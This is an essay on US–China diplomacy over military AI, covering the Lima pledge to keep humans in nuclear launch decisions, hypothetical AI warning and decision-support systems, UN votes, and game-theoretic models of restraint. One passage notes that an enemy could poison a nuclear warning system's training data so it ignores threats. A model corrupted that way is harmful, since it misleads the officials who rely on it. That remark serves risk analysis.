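China's reasons mostly have to be inferred, because its two accounts of the meeting don't give any and Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing. One plausible reason is that the Communist Party wants to keep control of the weapons. China's armed forces answer to the Party, and Xi chairs the commission that commands them. A machine that could launch nuclear missiles by itself would take that decision away from the Party's leadership. The 2025 white paper gives this explanation some support, because it describes the purpose of human control as "to prevent unauthorized actions". However, China published it a year after Lima, and the passage is about weapons in general.

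The other likely reason is China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that intends only to retaliate can wait until it is certain it has been attacked, provided enough of its weapons survive, for example on submarines. It has less need for software that decides within minutes, so it gives up little by promising not to use any. This reasoning would be weaker if China planned to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles landed, because its leaders would then have as little time as American ones.

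The two countries' different reasons for the agreement affect how far it can be extended. If China mainly wants the Party to keep the decision, it should be satisfied as long as the leadership gives the order, even if AI prepared the briefing. But the American fear of accidents applies to the briefing too, since a president could start a war by mistake because of bad information. The narrow Lima wording therefore suits the reason usually inferred for China, while the 2022 wording suits the American one.

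### Three systems that use AI

Suppose a nuclear-armed country installs three AI systems. All the numbers here are invented.

In a hypothetical warning system, a program shows officers only the events it marks as attacks. Satellites and radars register 10,000 harmless events a year that look a little like missile launches. The program catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly marks one harmless event in 10,000, which makes one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, the program raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A president who hears that it catches 99% of attacks may think an alarm almost certainly means an attack, when the chance is about 0.1%.

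The president still decides what to do, so the Lima sentence permits the program. Real software of this kind might also be harder to trust than the example implies. RSIS points out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats.

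A second program compares 40 possible responses, discards 37 and shows the president the other three in order of preference. The discarded responses may include waiting for more evidence. The missiles will land in 15 minutes, and officers need five of those minutes to confirm the alarm and brief the president. A president who spends three minutes on each of the three options has no time to consider another.

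The sentence permits this program too, because the president makes the choice. RSIS warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a model's recommendations, which can look more objective than a human adviser's. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed that makes AI attractive may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. In that case, a leader could lose effective control without handing the decision to a machine.

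The last system launches the country's missiles without a further order if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and all communication lines to the leadership have been down for 30 minutes. On an ordinary reading, the Lima statement rules this out because no person decides to fire. A government that wanted such a system could reply that its leader had already decided by choosing the conditions and switching the system on. That argument is weak because the leader could no longer call off the launch once the lines were down, but the statement does not specify when a human has to decide.

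The American, British and French pledge of 2022 would cover all three systems. Filtering warnings and ranking responses both inform a decision, so a person would have to be involved wherever those steps were critical. The pledge would not ban the software, but an officer might, for example, have to look at the raw radar data before an alarm reached the president.

The American command that runs the country's nuclear forces already uses AI. Kimball quotes its commander as saying in October 2024, a month before Lima, that advanced AI and data analytics provide "decision advantage". In March 2026 the next commander called AI "integral" to the command's mission and said it helped interpret "vast data streams". Neither remark shows which tasks the software performs, but both fit a program that filters data better than one that fires by itself.

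### The votes at the United Nations

A year after Lima, other countries tried to extend the principle. Mexico drafted a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, and told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the Lima sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It also calls for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in them, and calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, but it covers all three systems in the example.

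The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS reports that the United States voted against it and China abstained. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It also repeated the three governments' own pledge on informing and executing nuclear decisions. According to RSIS, China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.

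*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) also records doubts among some countries without nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field, and that it could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of a compromise and that the nuclear powers had still not supported the text.

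The votes suggest that Washington and Beijing agree only narrowly. Both accept that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but neither would support a text that extended this principle to the systems that prepare the decision. Their stated objections suggest that both also want to keep the benefits of AI in those systems for themselves.

However, a country's vote on a UN resolution also reflects its view of who wrote the text and whether the UN should handle the subject. The United States had already promised on its own much of what the resolution asked for, so its vote was hardly a rejection of human control. The Trump administration was also turning against UN texts on military AI in general. The United States had voted for a broader resolution on the subject in 2024, but it opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare,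 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained. On this evidence, China is more willing than the United States to let the UN discuss military AI, but no more willing to accept UN demands about its nuclear command.

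The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

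### Whether the sentence changed anything

A sceptic can argue, almost entirely from official statements, that the agreement changed little. The two presidents renounced giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which by Sullivan's own account nobody was about to do. The United States already had a stricter policy. The text does not define human control, and an outsider has no obvious way to check whether a government is complying. By July 2026, the statement had not led to the further work that Sullivan had hoped for. The Arms Control Association wrote then that there were no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

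The statement can be defended as setting a public standard. Before the Lima meeting, China had refused to endorse the principle of human control, and its main advocates among the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT were the United States, Britain and France. All five have now made some commitment to it. India told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. Bessent says that Trump and Xi have since applied it to other military decisions. A government that abandoned the principle would now have to justify its decision to all of these countries.

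It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Lima. Pakistan had endorsed the Seoul document before the two presidents met, and India might have made its statement anyway. The standard is also loose, because each country has chosen its own words. Russia has promised that human judgement will play "a decisive role", but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they lack a clear legal definition.

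Still, China did change its position, and other governments can cite that change. If China or the United States built a system that launched nuclear weapons when a preset condition was met, the other could quote that country's president against it. The quotation would be little help against software that filters warnings or ranks responses, because a human would still give the order.

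## The view that matching interests are enough

Washington probably accepted the Lima sentence because it feared an accidental war, and Beijing because the Party wants to keep control of its weapons. People who think matching interests are enough expect binding limits to come about the same way. Their argument goes back to the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they wrote that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants", in keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war breaks out. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces the main passage.

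This was a bold claim at the time. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s an American who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding "soft on Communism". Even committed cold warriors accepted that the two countries could negotiate on some issues. Schelling and Halperin went further by finding common interests in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. One was crisis stability, which makes both sides safer whatever they think of each other.

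The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed something similar in courts. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. For example, two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one for its own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine. People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires, as when they all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. The Lima sentence is closer to this second kind of agreement, since neither government has said which systems the sentence rules out. Within a country, a judge can later decide what such a principle requires, but the United States and China have no judge over them.

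### American and Chinese versions of the argument

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China. They thought his preference for deals based on shared interests rather than shared values might make one easier, because Washington would no longer be defending a liberal world order that Beijing rejects. Each country would check that the other was keeping its promises, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

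Chinese authors make similar arguments. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, Qi Haotian argues that the two countries can work together on specific dangers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, without agreeing on political values. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that only state laboratories used to have. Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, proposes a "transactional" dialogue that can start before the two governments trust each other, in which they work out what each wants and then trade in small steps.

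Few of these authors expect a treaty soon. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks each country should make its AI safer because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". He calls trust between them unrealistic and unnecessary, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

Matching interests can make a treaty unnecessary. If each government would test its own models anyway, neither needs a treaty requiring it to. A binding limit is useful only where a government would hold back if its rival did, but would otherwise go ahead.

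### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two governments decide every year whether to keep a limit on AI or break it. If both keep it, each scores 3. If both break it and race, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, that government scores 5 and the other scores 0. If they chose only once, both would break the limit, because breaking it scores higher whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Sheng uses the same model for the US–China rivalry.

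The governments choose again every year, however, so each can threaten to respond. Suppose each keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then races for good. A cheater gains 2 points this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on *w*, the weight the government gives each year relative to the year before. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if *w* is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 or more. At a weight of 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 points and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

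The weight depends on patience and on how likely the agreement is to last. A government might value next year at 90% of this year but see a one-in-five chance that a new leader will scrap the deal. Its weight is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still enough.

The calculation is the same whether a government scores joint restraint at 3 because it fears accidents or because it wants to keep power. The two governments' scores can also differ. If China scored cheating alone at only 4, it would need a weight of (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 0.33.

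But a government's beliefs affect the scores it starts with. Jervis argues that while people in the Cold War thought of war as an absolute struggle, they could not see the military measures that would have helped both sides. The model also assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to joint racing, and for a general slowdown in AI neither appears to. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has flatly rejected calls from industry for a slowdown, and that China's foreign ministry answered them with a warning against "fear-mongering". Patience cannot produce a limit that neither side wants, so the candidates have to be narrower than a general slowdown.

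Each government must also notice cheating quickly. If detection takes two years instead of one, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The two governments must agree on what counts as cheating, or one may start racing in response to something the other thought was allowed. Even if all these conditions hold, they may still race, because racing is the best response to a rival that is expected to race.

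### When the gain from cheating rises

The main objection is that interests change. Suppose an American or Chinese laboratory finds a method that would let its country break into the other's military networks, and the score for cheating alone rises from 5 to 9. The required weight rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. The government with a weight of 0.72 kept the limit last year but now does better by breaking it, though it is no less honest or patient. If the breakthrough gave a lead that the rival could never close, the cheater would keep its high score every year, and it would do better by cheating however much weight it put on the future.

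Unpredictable breakthroughs are a bigger problem for agreements on AI than they were for agreements on nuclear weapons. Sullivan notes that governments basically knew what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts on AI disagree about whether its full effects are decades or a few years away. Negotiators can't easily allow for a breakthrough when nobody knows how big it will be or when it will come.

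Restraint can also become harder to sustain even without a breakthrough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their most advanced AI but keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could advance. In Gan's main example, the weaker country starts six months behind. It needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. This leaves the leader less time to detect the programme and respond, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

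Rivals with equal computing power have even less time. The weaker country can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring cost the two would never agree to a pause. Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the time to respond shrinks under any values, as long as computing power keeps growing and the models stay frozen.

Political disputes can weaken an agreement by making its future less certain. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, describes a dispute in which American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. The centre warns that more such disputes could undermine the dialogue that both governments want.

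### Terms that allow for changing interests

Defenders of the interest argument can reply that a treaty doesn't have to be permanent. A pause can end before a country has time to gain from cheating. In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating in month 12 needs 8.6 months to catch up, so if the pause ends in month 18, the leader resumes work while still ahead. But a fixed end date undermines restraint when cheating brings an immediate gain, as in the yearly game. Both sides cheat in the last year because there is no later cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the year before, and so on back to the start. Short terms therefore work best when both sides expect to renew them or when cheating takes longer than the term to bring a gain.

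A review clause commits the parties to reconsider the terms on set dates. If the gain from cheating has risen to 9, they could bring the required weight back to 0.5 by making joint restraint worth 5 instead of 3. Doing safety research during the pause is one way to raise that value. When Gan adds a verified promise by both countries to do equal amounts of this research, the pause remains worthwhile for about 25 months instead of 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The parties would do better to bargain before a breakthrough, since a government that already has one has less reason to offer anything.

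An exit clause lets a government leave a treaty legally if it gives advance notice. The ABM Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed as enemies, required six months' notice. This gives the rival time to prepare, so a government that leaves openly gains little more than it would if both sides were racing. The clause does not stop a government from cheating in secret.

Side payments compensate the party that is more tempted to cheat. Suppose both governments give future payoffs a weight of 0.7, and the gain from cheating rises to 9 for only one of them. That government now needs a weight of at least 0.75 to keep the limit, so the agreement fails. If the other government pays it half a point for every year of restraint, the weight it needs falls to about 0.69. The weight the paying government needs rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, which is still below 0.7, so both can keep the limit. If the gain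 rises to 9 for both, no payment between them helps, because paying makes the payer more tempted to cheat.

Access to American chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for an agreement. Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* summarises an essay by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who would scrap the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes replacing the controls with rules on computing power that apply equally to both countries.

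Sheehan rejects any such trade, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. That is a good argument about research, which takes real effort, but a weaker one about limits on things inspectors can count, since a government can respect a ceiling it doesn't believe in. A more serious problem with the trade is that the chips would add to China's computing power and so, on Gan's reasoning, shorten the time China would need to catch up by cheating. Washington is also not offering the trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of the September talks in New York.

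### Limits both governments might want

Four limits could appeal to both governments for their own reasons. The costs listed are inferences from current policy.

| Limit | Why they might want it | What Washington would give up | What Beijing would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public release of models that help outsiders make biological or chemical weapons | Both fear terrorists and criminals | Its policy of leaving the review of new models voluntary | The freedom to release its strongest models openly and win users abroad |
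| No major military strike without a person's approval | Washington fears accidents, and Beijing probably wants the Party to keep command | Fully automated responses | Fully automated responses |
| Tests for loss of control before release | A runaway system could harm both, wherever it was built | Some of its lead in testing methods | Sole authority over how it tests Chinese models |
| A pause in training more capable models | Both would gain time for safety research | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up |

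Keeping weapons-related capabilities from third parties is the most promising of these, because neither government gains if terrorists obtain them. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse. Without them, attackers can use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". How well each country's safeguards work therefore depends partly on the other's, so an agreement would add something to what each would do alone.

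Such a limit would probably require the two governments to restrict which open models companies may release, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. Bessent expected the talks to cover both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo. But Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy off the agenda. Excluding it would make the talks easier, though it would also leave out much of what a binding limit would need to cover.

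Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than missile sites, and he thinks such efforts will probably work only if the major powers act "with shared purpose". If he is right, matching interests may not be enough even in the areas where the two countries' interests are closest.

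Sharing tests for loss of control has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission. AI safety technology is harder to share because it often has other uses too, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. But he warns that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it.

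The two leaders have endorsed human involvement in military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. A pause would be even harder to agree on, because it would preserve the American lead. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), states often use arms control talks to gain an advantage over their rivals, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to pause now had this aim.

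All four limits would require greater concessions than the Lima sentence, and even that took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan. By agreeing to it, Beijing took a different position from Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

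## The view that binding limits need a shared concept of stability

Washington and Beijing could agree on the Lima sentence because it required little of them. A limit on what each may build would be harder to comply with, and the two governments would still be interpreting it long after its negotiators had retired. People who hold the second view think governments can keep to such a limit for that long only if they share an understanding of the danger.

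### What a concept of stability tells negotiators

The main example given for this view is Cold War arms control. Negotiators decided what to restrict using the theory of stability that Schelling and Halperin helped to develop. According to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the theory was that treaties should limit both weapons that can destroy the other side's nuclear forces and defences that can stop its retaliation.

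The theory also helps with cases a treaty does not mention. Two governments that shared it would both see why software for finding submarines was a problem, though they might still disagree about what to do.

Governments that accepted a rule for different reasons have no shared purpose to guide how they interpret it. Suppose the United States and China banned major military strikes without a person's approval, and China then fitted its warships with missiles that automatically hit any base that fires on them. An American official who wanted the ban because software makes mistakes would call this a breach. A Chinese official who wanted it to keep the Party in command might reply that the system complied because the Party's own officers had switched it on, and each could cite the ban's wording in support.

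### How American ideas reached Moscow

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made the historical argument in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which traces nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts recognised as having knowledge that governments need. Its members share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

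Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and Adler argues that leaders therefore took their expectations from experts' models. In the 1950s, economists, physicists and strategists at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere developed their ideas about stability by studying how easily an attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. The American government then chose these ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials, and the two governments built them into the 1972 ABM Treaty.

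The ideas first met resistance in the United States. Adler writes that most senior American officers found the theories "odd", because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces. The experts belonged to several factions that had enough in common to unite against their rivals. The Soviets did not accept the ideas at once either. Adler quotes an account of early East–West talks in which Western delegates often said they should be able to convince the Eastern ones "by logical argument".

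If Adler is right, one rival can develop a concept and the other can adopt it later, provided their experts keep meeting and both governments listen to them.

### Whether the treaty would have come anyway

The main objection is that the two superpowers would have wanted the treaty even without the theory. By the early 1970s, each could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike, and each would have had to spend heavily on defences that the other could overwhelm by building more missiles. Structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by their relative power, would expect two states in that position to accept a limit. Soviet leaders may have accepted the treaty because of the cost of defences and adopted the American vocabulary afterwards.

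Adler answers that a government's interests depend partly on its beliefs about cause and effect. A government can recognize that it and its rival are vulnerable to each other without concluding that it should stay vulnerable. A leader who considers only the immediate effect of a missile shield sees that it saves lives. Leaders see a gain in giving up the shield only if they expect the rival to respond to it with more missiles, and the experts' models were about that response.

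This answer is good for Washington, where one can trace the ideas from the experts to the government's proposals, but weaker for Moscow. Soviet leaders faced cost pressures and heard the American arguments in the same years, so the treaty alone does not show which led them to agree.

The later history counts more heavily against the view. Cameron reports that American and Russian observers credit the negotiations for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces, with giving the two governments a better common understanding of strategic stability. If they are right, the governments gained part of that understanding during the negotiations, not before them. Cameron also re-examines the standard account, writing that American policymakers "allegedly" sought to make stability the cornerstone of arms control. His title suggests they had another aim, to stay ahead.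 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" after the early 1970s because negotiators had lost sight of stability, yet the two governments went on signing treaties.

So even the superpowers probably did not strictly need a shared concept of stability to sign a treaty. The more modest claim still stands that, without such a concept, limits are easier to agree on than to keep once the technology changes.

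### Chinese and American ideas of nuclear stability

Chinese experts do not all mean the same thing by strategic stability. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist describes two schools. One, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses the term for the overall stability of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This school is influential among scholars of international relations and people who conduct foreign policy. The other, which has narrower influence and includes the specialist and the military scholar Lu Yin, uses the term much as the American theorists did, for low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or join an arms race.

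The broad meaning of strategic stability is not new. Li's essay *中美战略稳定初探* ("A first look at China–US strategic stability"), from China's National Defence University, quotes Barack Obama on US–China relations and already looks "beyond strategic weapons".

Even Chinese experts who use the narrow meaning of stability disagree with Washington about what follows from it. The first dispute is over mutual vulnerability, in which each country accepts that the other could retaliate with terrible effect. Washington has never settled whether to accept this condition. Some Americans regard China's ability to retaliate as unavoidable. Others say the United States cannot accept it, and they worry that a China safe from nuclear attack would be bolder with its conventional forces.

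According to the Brookings essay, American weapons programmes suggest that the United States rejects strategic stability with China. The United States hunts Chinese submarines, is trying to track mobile missiles from space and builds interceptors that could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. For years, American officials said their missile defences were not directed at China. Then the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a planned national missile defence system. Guo Xiaobing, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, called it the first such system that Washington has openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. The essay concludes that, from a Chinese perspective, the United States has publicly abandoned strategic stability.

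Arsenal size and transparency are harder to separate. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads and would probably have over 1,000 by 2030, while the United States had more than 3,000. Americans see rapid growth in China's arsenal, but the Brookings author thinks China is making sure that it can retaliate, and says Americans have grown used to superiority.

An invented example shows why the weaker country might keep the size of its arsenal secret. Suppose China has 300 warheads, an American first strike would destroy 90% of them, and interceptors would stop 25 of the 30 left. Five would get through, and a reckless president might accept that. But if Washington thinks China could have as many as 600, then 60 might survive and 35 get through. Publishing the true number would remove the protection this uncertainty gives China. However, the uncertainty also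 gives American planners a reason to prepare for 600. Chinese experts call the policy "quantitative ambiguity". According to the essay, it stopped being enough as American sensors improved, so China also put missiles on submarines and land vehicles.

Unlike Chinese experts who defend secrecy, Wu of Renmin University argues in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation help nuclear powers avoid miscalculation. Wu draws this lesson from US–Soviet negotiations and wants Beijing to use that history in working out its own approach to arms control.

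The two countries also differ over no first use. China pledged in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has never made the same pledge. American nuclear weapons have wider roles, which Biden's 2022 nuclear policy listed as deterring aggression, assuring allies and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. China could sign a mutual pledge without changing its declared policy, but the United States would have to tell its allies that it would never answer a conventional attack on them with nuclear weapons. It also could not check whether China meant its own promise.

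Some specialists in both countries therefore share much of the concept, but neither government has adopted it (or "selected" it, in Adler's terms) as the basis for dealing with the other. The Brookings author suspects that Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop decision-makers from abandoning it.

The meetings through which ideas might spread have also broken down repeatedly. In the early 1990s, China showed American scientists its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. According to the essay, Washington had offered a return visit to the Nevada Test Site and then refused it. An exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Another series of meetings ran in California from 1998 to 2016, but after 2001 the George W. Bush administration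 asked the organisers to drop strategic stability from the agenda. This is the Chinese account. The Americans behind the Cox Report saw the same contacts as an opening for espionage, and Senator Blumenthal sees an AI channel the same way today.

### The arms control talks of November 2023

The governments tried again on 6 November 2023, when Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, in Washington. The ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) calls the exchange "in-depth, candid and constructive" and lists broad subjects such as the NPT, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, and export controls. Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* quotes the State Department's statement, which stressed greater Chinese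 nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risk, including in outer space.

Nine days later at Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed on further working-level consultations on arms control, according to the White House readout quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. In January 2024, a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas. On 17 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

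Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, suspects that Taiwan was not the only reason for the suspension. He points to Lin's full explanation, which also mentioned other American actions, and to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. China may also have wanted to keep its arsenal secret while enlarging it. If secrecy protects a small arsenal, China had little to gain from talks in which the United States mainly asked for transparency.

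China's suspension of nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan can be used to argue for or against the second view. The suspension makes sense to someone who thinks of stability as a quality of the whole relationship, which includes the arms sales, while an American who thinks of it as a nuclear balance sees two unrelated matters. But Beijing may simply have wanted to punish the US for the arms sales and picked talks that it valued little, in which case a shared concept of stability would not have kept the talks going.

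### A Chinese phrase in an American fact sheet

Since May 2026, both governments have used the vocabulary of arms control to describe their relationship. CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) says that Xi proposed the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to Trump in Beijing on 14 May, and that Trump endorsed it. A Beijing think tank report dated the day before, CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), uses similar words, calling for a relationship that is "strategic, constructive, and stable".

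On 17 May the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, counts Trump's acceptance of this Chinese framework among the summit's surprises, because adopting one is politically awkward for an American president. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth repeated the phrase at a security conference in Singapore two weeks later.

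Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained what China means by constructive strategic stability in remarks reproduced in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*. He said the relationship should be based mainly on cooperation, with competition kept within proper limits, manageable differences and an expectation of peace. As a "bottom line", each country must respect the other's core interests, political system and right to development, and abide by the three joint communiqués, which set out the two governments' understandings on Taiwan. Wang did not mention warheads, first strikes or missile defence. Shen Yi of Fudan University says outright in China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained* that the concept extends the traditional concept of strategic stability to politics, economics, technology and global governance.

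The White House gave no comparable definition. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts and finds that the American one emphasised trade deals. It called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement and omitted Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue between the countries. Liu writes that Washington wants "economic calm" while Beijing wants "political caution".

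Trump told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", though he would not say that anyone had made a commitment. In *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Davenport (2026) notes that Wang's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. Judging by these public accounts, the two governments had not agreed in May on what, if anything, the phrase meant for arms control, whatever the presidents said in private.

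Analysts disagree about what Beijing wants from the new stability label. In *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, Nye calls it a downgrade because it is the first Chinese label for the relationship since the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 to drop partnership and cooperation as the leading idea. He also thinks it lets Beijing blame Washington in advance, because Chinese officials can call any future tariff, export control or arms sale a breach of the stability that Trump accepted. The point about blame is stronger. Wang put cooperation first when he explained the label, which fits poorly with a downgrade, but a *People's Daily* commentary on the phrase did warn against seeking competitive advantage by tying others' hands and feet.

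Export controls on chips could count as destabilising under Wang's definition because they interfere with China's right to development, but Washington regards them as a safeguard. If negotiators made "strategic stability" the purpose of an AI agreement, each government could cite that purpose against the other.

In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, combined wording from both sides when he spoke of a constructive relationship of strategic stability with "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Of those three terms, only "fairness" and "reciprocity" come from the White House version. This could be the start of a shared vocabulary, although neither government has tied any of the wording to a specific number or weapon.

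### The three-power declaration of 19 November

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen uses "strategic stability" in a sense closer to the older meaning. It places the term beside Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, and it promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The published accounts do not show who proposed the wording.

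| Text | What "strategic stability" refers to | Limits on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | The nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union | Binding cuts |
| White House fact sheet, May 2026 | A relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" | None |
| Wang Yi's explanation, May 2026 | Cooperation, limited competition, managed differences and peace | None |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Undefined, but beside promises on nuclear risk | None |

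Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the promised dialogue has no time frame. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The repeated sentence about nuclear war is weak evidence of restraint, because the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

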